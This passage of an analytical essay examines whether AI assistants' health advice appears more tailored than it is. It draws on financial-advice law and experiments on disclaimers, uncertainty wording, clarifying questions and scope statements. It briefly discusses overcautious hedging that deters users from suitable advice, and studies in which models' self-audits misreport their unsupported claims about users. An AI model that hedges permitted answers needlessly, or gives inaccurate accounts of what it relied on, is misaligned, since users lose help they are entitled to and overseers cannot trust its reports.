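| Both personal and general | 24% | 33% |
| General | 53% | 34% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |
| Not sure | 6% | 10% |

Despite the warning, 38% thought Kai's advice was at least partly personal. But only 52% thought so about advice that was tailored, so people had trouble telling the two apart. Some of the errors must come from unfamiliar terms, because a third of participants called the tailored advice general.

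Another question avoids those terms. When participants were asked what responsibilities Kai had, 38% included considering their financial circumstances, although he had just told them he would not. This is better evidence that people expect general advice to take account of their circumstances, but it still doesn't show that they thought the term deposit was right for them. That would have been worth asking, since someone with credit card debt is usually better off paying that off first.

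The survey also can't show whether the warning helped, because everyone saw it. Some interviewees said they might miss such a warning. Others assumed that an adviser would point out any problem, or that firms used warnings only to protect themselves. ASIC had planned to look for a better name than "general advice" but dropped the idea after further research. It reported in *Findings from consumer research on 'general advice' label* (2021) that a new label alone was unlikely to prevent confusion.

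In the interviews and group discussions, participants were more likely to see advice as personal if the customer had shared personal details, even when the adviser never referred to them. If the same is true of AI assistants, reply A might also seem personal to the woman with the sore knee, because she has just described her situation. Removing the echoed detail, "since you're 62", would then help less than one might hope. Other participants thought an adviser had asked too few questions for the advice to be personal. A user who reasoned this way might notice that the assistant had never asked about her kidneys.

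### Targeted support in the UK

The UK has created a category between general guidance and personal advice. Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", ready-made suggestions about pensions and investments for groups of customers with common characteristics. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that when they do this, firms don't have to apply the usual suitability requirements to each person. In *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance leave about 23 million people underserved.

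In return, firms have to disclose how they arrived at a suggestion. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, customers must be able to understand three things:

- The suggestion rests on limited information and is not individualised advice.
- The firm has placed the customer in a group with particular characteristics.
- The firm has made certain assumptions about people in that group.

Firms must also call the service "targeted support", a name that another law firm, Freshfields, says is meant to make clear that it is not personalized advice. CMS's *Targeted support* advises firms to define each group by the characteristics that exclude people as well as those that include them. A suggestion about painkillers written this way might be "ibuprofen, for adults under 60 without kidney disease". The consumer organization Which? (2025) warned that people who hadn't asked for targeted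 support might not know beforehand that it isn't individualized.

In *Reading between the lines*, FCA researchers Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested mock-ups before the rules were final. They asked 8,947 UK adults to imagine a message from their bank suggesting that they invest some of their savings. The fullest standard version included a statement that the suggestion did not fully consider their individual circumstances. Even so, 51% of the people who saw this version agreed that the bank intended it as personalized financial advice, compared with 40% of those who saw only general information about investing.

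The two messages also differed in substance, so wording alone may not explain the 11-point gap. People who saw the suggestion did not become detectably more willing to invest or look at other options. As in the Harborview experiment, a message could seem more personal without clearly affecting decisions, although these decisions were hypothetical.

In a companion note on pensions with the same title, Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025) report two smaller experiments. One message suggested paying more into a pension, and the other suggested taking money out flexibly. The table shows the effect, in all three experiments, of adding details about what the firm had based its suggestion on and what it might have missed.

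| Effect of the added information | Investing savings | Paying more into a pension | Taking money from a pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall understanding | No detectable change | Up 0.41 points out of 9 | Up 0.51 points out of 9 |
| Seen as intended as personalized advice | No detectable change | No detectable change | Fell |
| Willing to follow the suggestion | No detectable change | Rose from 24% to 39% | 41% and 44% (could be chance) |

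The researchers suggest that the short investment message may already have covered the main points. The short pension messages said only that the suggestion was appropriate for people in similar circumstances. In both pension experiments, the longer message also seemed to make people less likely to hold the provider responsible for checking that the suggestion suited them personally. The share who did so was 40% with the short message and 31% with the long one in the first experiment, and 41% and 28% in the second, though the researchers did not test these differences statistically.

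The rise from 24% to 39% suggests that admitting the limits of advice doesn't necessarily put people off, and may even make them more willing to follow it. But the longer message also offered a calculator and echoed the customer's age group and salary band, so the experiment can't separate the effect of echoing from the effect of admitting limits.

None of the three experiments can show whether the extra information protects people whom a suggestion does not fit, because the researchers recruited people for whom the suggestions might be appropriate and screened out many of the others. *Designing Targeted Support Report* (2026), by the UK financial industry body TISA, has a similar limitation. In its trial of nearly 5,000 adults, people invested more when recommendations matched their attitudes, such as their attitude to risk, than when recommendations were based on demographics alone. That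 is an effect of real tailoring, and investing more is not always the right decision.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants goes

If reply B were about a fund instead of a painkiller, its wording would be the kind that both legal tests cover. If an assistant displays a general disclaimer, then discusses the user's circumstances and recommends something "for your situation", the conversation may undo the disclaimer, much as Westpac's calls did.

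But the legal tests determine when a firm owes a customer a duty. Once advice counts as personal, the firm must do some of the work it appeared to have done, such as checking that a product is suitable. These rules cover financial products, so they don't protect the woman with the sore knee. A licensed adviser who risks a penalty for making generic advice look personal also has a reason not to mention a customer's details out of habit. When the adviser does mention them, that is better evidence that the advice took them into account than a mention from an assistant that faces no similar penalty.

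Westpac already held its customers' savings as a trustee, and the High Court judges thought this gave the customers reason to expect Westpac to act in their interests. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may create a similar expectation without having the same legal duty.

Westpac also had an obvious commercial motive, because it earned fees on the money it brought in. An AI developer may want satisfied users, but it has no obvious stake in whether someone takes ibuprofen or paracetamol. This makes deliberate mis-selling less likely, but it may also make users less careful. In the FCA's investment experiment, more than 70% of the people who saw a suggestion thought its purpose was to make money for the bank. Someone asking an assistant about a sore knee has less reason to suspect this, so she may more readily believe that the advice fits her.

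## Whether assistants should mark how far an answer applies

A firm that offers targeted support has to tell customers what its suggestion assumes about them. An AI developer could train an assistant to do the same when it recommends a painkiller. The case for doing so depends on whether such statements stop people from following unsuitable advice, and on how many people they deter from following suitable advice.

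### Six ways to mark an answer

The table shows six ways to change reply B. A scope statement lists the facts assumed in an answer and the people to whom the answer would not apply.

| Marker | In a reply about the knee | What the woman learns about her own case |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Check important information." | Nothing |
| Expression of uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen should ease your knee." | The advice may be wrong, for reasons unknown |
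| Scope statement | "This assumes that your kidneys are healthy. It isn't for people with kidney disease." | Which fact matters |
| Conditional answer | "If you have kidney disease, don't take ibuprofen until you've asked a doctor. If you don't, check with a pharmacist, because you're over 60." | Which fact matters, and what to do either way |
| Clarifying question | "Do you have kidney disease, or take a diuretic or blood pressure tablets?" | Which facts matter, before she sees any advice |
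| Leaving out idle details | Reply A, without "since you're 62" | Nothing, but the reply no longer suggests that her age shaped the advice |

The general disclaimer and the expression of uncertainty mostly raise doubts about whether the advice is true. The scope statement, the conditional answer and the clarifying question all mention kidney disease, so the woman can consider whether she has it. To help people whose kidney disease is undiagnosed, they would also have to mention something those people can observe, such as taking blood pressure tablets.

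A conditional answer does more than a scope statement because it also tells readers outside the scope what to do instead. It can become unwieldy, since five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways. But an assistant rarely has to separate them all, because many combinations lead to the same advice to ask a pharmacist.

If an assistant leaves out details about the user that did not affect its advice, the details it does mention are better evidence of what mattered, although this adds no warning about how far the answer applies.

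### The argument and its objections

The case for marking has four premises, and each faces an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Readers can't see which facts an answer took into account | Telling them may not help, because people ignore warnings or get used to them |
| The assistant can tell them | Models give unreliable reports of what they relied on |
| A marker reduces mistaken acceptance more than correct acceptance | Hedging also drives people away from good advice |
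| The benefit is worth the extra reading and effort | Questions and caveats burden every user in order to protect a few |

Readers can't see how an assistant used their details, but many do seem willing to check its answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Their trust in the chatbot's answers was not detectably correlated with how much they said they checked (r = 0.01). People may overstate how often they check, since about a third of the participants Yazan and colleagues tracked never opened an ordinary website.

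The checks people report also seem better at catching false statements than poor fit. When Pyae asked people what they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 52% chose numbers. Reply B would pass both checks. People also can't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking. If a marker named kidney disease, a willing reader would at least know what to check.

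The objection that self-reports are unreliable applies most strongly to sentences like "I took your age into account", which describe how the model produced its answer. In the MirageBench tests, the models whose self-audits reported the fewest unsupported claims about users tended to make the most. Self-audits are more useful for comparing claims by the same model. Sun and colleagues found that, given one supported and one unsupported claim by the same model, its audit would rank the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

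But a scope statement can describe the limits of the advice without describing how the model reached it. "This isn't for people with kidney disease" is a claim about ibuprofen that anyone can check against the label. An assistant can make that claim truthfully whether or not it can report how it chose its recommendation. It still has to know which facts are decisive, and even strong models are worse at finding missing information than at other parts of a medical conversation. Given the objection, the assistant should state what would change the advice and avoid claims about what it considered.

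Stating an assumption about the user also gives her a chance to correct it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had 12 models keep notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred attributes at a roughly steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. The prompt told the models to preserve their existing notes, so the pilot shows only that inferences can build up this way. If an assistant has wrongly inferred that a user is in good health, she can't correct the mistake until she sees it.

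### General disclaimers

Explicit medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from chatbot answers by 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 common health questions from internet searches and asked 17 language models each question three times. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

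| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. So even in 2022, readers with questions like the one about the knee almost never saw a disclaimer.

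Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so they would have recorded reply C as having none. Their figures do not show whether models became less careful about who their advice was for. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, which leaves out website notices such as ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes. They want developers to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case.

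The loss matters only if disclaimers work, and the written ones researchers have tested mostly do not change what readers think. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived scientific text written by AI. In a German experiment with 508 adults, some participants read a warning that a chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor, and then saw its advice on sunscreen. The warning did not detectably reduce their trust in the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such information, but excluding them did not substantially change the results.

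An earlier study by Metzger and colleagues (2024) also found that limitation disclaimers did not reduce trust, although *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites it as evidence that disclaimers work. These results do not prove that disclaimers fail to prevent mistakes. The sunscreen advice, for example, was accurate, so participants who kept trusting it were not making an error.

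*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, predicts that most users will ignore ChatGPT's small notice. The notice appears under every answer, so even users who read it can't use it to tell which answers fit their situation.

Spoken disclaimers are harder to miss. Bickmore et al. (2021) tested medical advice from voice assistants and found that people who heard a disclaimer were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting. This is clear evidence that the disclaimer affected intentions, but it could not distinguish people who needed a doctor from those who didn't.

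In the same experiment, people who heard the assistant correctly paraphrase their question were more likely to say they would follow its advice. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04, but their test statistic (a chi-squared of 3.1) gives about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test, so the finding is weak. People may also have had good reason to respond this way, because a correct paraphrase is evidence that a voice assistant has heard the question properly.

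### Expressed uncertainty

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their measures from an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the rest saw recorded answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For some people, certain answers opened in the first person, with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

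When the AI expressed no uncertainty, people agreed with it 81% of the time and got 64% of answers right. When it sometimes expressed uncertainty in the first person, they agreed 75% of the time and got 73% right. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without any AI got 74% right, so the first-person wording roughly offset the loss of accuracy caused by an assistant that was wrong half the time.

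An exploratory analysis shows how often people accepted individual answers with and without the uncertain opening.

| Wording | Right answers accepted, without → with uncertainty | Wrong answers accepted, without → with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |

The markers mostly made people more reluctant to accept any answer, good or bad. With the first-person wording, mistaken acceptance fell by about eight percentage points and correct acceptance by three, but this gap is weaker support than it seems for the premise that markers reduce mistaken acceptance more. The measure of how well people tell good answers from bad, d′, rose only from 1.26 to 1.29, and with the impersonal wording it fell from 1.18 to 0.91. Making people more reluctant can still be worthwhile when mistakes are serious.

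More detailed displays of uncertainty did no better in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, as a single score for the whole answer, as separate scores for each step of its reasoning, or as red shading on individual words. None of the displays detectably improved participants' accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

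Two of them had effects that a warning should not have. The shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The scores for reasoning steps made people less likely to click the links in an answer (32%, compared with 56% without scores) and less likely to search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability and felt less need for outside sources. A long list of assumptions could have the same effect if it makes people think the assistant has already done the checking.

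The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were also unreliable, so people who heeded them did not necessarily do better. A preliminary experiment on citations was more encouraging. Expressed uncertainty made people less likely to adopt an answer when its citation did not support it, and made little difference when the citation did. Participants in that experiment could check the citation. A marker that mentions kidney disease similarly gives the reader something to compare with her own case, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves her to guess what the problem is.

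A strong hedge can stop almost everyone from relying on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These figures are rough, because the published rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Even so, an assistant that wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's ibuprofen" could deter nearly everyone from taking it, including people with healthy kidneys whose sore knees it might help.

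### Asking before answering

Reply C starts with a question, which seems the most careful option. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment, each with three fixed requirements. Half the participants received the assistant's plan straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers.

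Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement. In the lock task, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself. It would then suggest a lock she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, though she needed it within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a plan that met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
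| Accepted a plan that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Pointed out the broken requirement | 38% | 30% (could be chance) |

Of the experiments with AI assistants described so far, this one comes closest to measuring inflation. The researchers knew which plans did not fit the participant's case, and people accepted 13 percentage points more of those plans after answering questions. The measure is imperfect because the questions changed the substance of the plans as well as how personal they seemed. A plan that followed someone's preferences was better for them in that respect, which probably explains some of the extra acceptance.

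The assistant's questions seem to have drawn people's attention away from errors in the parts of the task they covered. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a plan with an error in a part that a question had covered, such as installation, while 43% accepted a plan with an error in the part that no question had covered. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat part of a task as settled once they have discussed it, but they can't separate this from the effect of people seeing their own preference reflected in the plan.

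Participants who answered questions felt better understood by the assistant and saw less need to double-check its plans. Their general trust in it did not detectably change, so a developer who monitored only trust would have missed the problem.

Reply C's question, unlike these, asks about the decisive fact itself, so the assistant can change its advice if the woman says yes. The remaining risk comes from facts the assistant doesn't ask about. After answering a question about her kidneys, she may assume the assistant has dealt with safety, even though it never asked about stomach ulcers.

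This experiment gives little support to the objection that questions burden users. Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort, and they rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. But the assistant asked just two questions per task, each with two options, and the researchers had chosen the best of several candidates. An assistant that asked many questions about a minor task would presumably get worse ratings. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which poor questions hindered people's searches.

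They propose that assistants show which requirements they have checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They also warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check even less. They did not test either idea. The FCA's pension experiments are the closest trials of stated assumptions, but they did not settle whether a scope statement protects the people it is meant for.

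### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions tell models to make a safe guess when a user's intent is unclear, and to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. They also ask models to express uncertainty, especially where a wrong answer could do serious harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous and to be open about its confidence. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

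These policies allow every marker in the table. But their instructions about clarifying questions mostly concern unclear requests, and the woman's request for a painkiller for her knee is clear. The assistant doesn't know whether her kidneys are healthy, but it could follow these instructions and never ask. A more useful instruction would tell a model to consider whether some unstated fact would change the answer and, if so, to ask about that fact or mention it.

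Developers have begun to design some products to ask users questions. Zheng and colleagues point to OpenAI's documentation for its deep research tool and Anthropic's documentation for building agents, which both cover such questions. Asking first makes sense when an agent is about to spend half an hour on a report, since a wrong assumption would waste the whole effort. An assistant can answer a question about a painkiller in seconds, but a mistake may do the user much more harm than a wasted report.

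### When a marker does more harm than good

People who cannot use good advice because an assistant has hedged are also worse off. Somebody who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may have no substitute for a clear answer about her tenancy. A marker does more good than harm when

q × m × h > (1 − q) × c × b

Here *q* is the share of readers whom the advice does not fit. The marker lowers mistaken acceptance among them by *m* and correct acceptance among everyone else by *c*. Each mistaken acceptance does harm *h*, and each correct one brings benefit *b*. The formula leaves out the time spent reading the marker.

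For first-person uncertainty in Kim and colleagues' experiment, *m* was about 8.4 percentage points and *c* was 3.0. Suppose a marker had the same effects on advice that fits only some readers.

| Share of readers the advice does not fit | How large the harm must be, relative to the good |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 35 times |
| 13% | More than 2.4 times |
| 30% | More than 0.8 times |

The middle row uses the CDC's estimate of how common kidney disease is at ages 45 to 64. At that rate, a marker on the ibuprofen advice would be easy to justify, because kidney injury is far worse than a few more days of a sore knee. In the top row, only a very serious harm would justify the same marker. Readers would also find it irrelevant 99 times out of 100, so they would likely learn to skip it.

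The table also shows why better tailoring could make markers unnecessary. If an assistant could see the woman's recent blood tests and used them, it would seldom recommend ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease, so *q* would fall and the case for a warning would weaken. This is the strongest reason not to make today's markers permanent. But it holds only if the assistant has the decisive fact and uses it, which is impossible when no test has found the disease.

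A marker that names the decisive fact should have a smaller *c* than a vague hedge. A reader who knows her kidneys are healthy can ignore "this isn't for people with kidney disease", but she can't tell whether "I'm not sure" applies to her. If so, scope statements and conditional answers would be worthwhile for a wider range of questions than vague hedges. This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have compared these markers among people for whom the advice is wrong.

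### Matching the marker to the question

The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is that some unstated fact would change the answer.

| | A decisive fact is unlikely | A decisive fact is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Plain answer, such as how to remove a wine stain | Conditional answer, such as which houseplant to buy for a sunny or a shady room |
| High stakes | Scope statement, such as that paracetamol suits most headaches but not someone whose cold remedy already contains it | Clarifying question, such as whether someone who wants ibuprofen has kidney disease |

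Leaving out idle details suits all four kinds of question, because it shortens replies and removes nothing the reader needs. The benefit is probably small, since the advice would still be incomplete.

Expressions of uncertainty are most useful when the evidence itself is in doubt, for example about whether a new supplement works. In an answer about ibuprofen for a sore knee, they lead readers to doubt the evidence for the drug, when the uncertainty is about whether the answer applies to them. General written disclaimers have the weakest support for any of these questions, although a company may have legal reasons to keep them.

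A clarifying question works only if the user can answer it. If she doesn't know whether her kidneys are healthy, the assistant can give a conditional answer, or suggest paracetamol if she can take it and talking to a pharmacist. If she says that her kidneys are healthy and that she takes no other medicines, the assistant should still mention conditions it hasn't asked about, such as stomach ulcers, because she may be less likely to think of them herself after two reassuring questions about her health.
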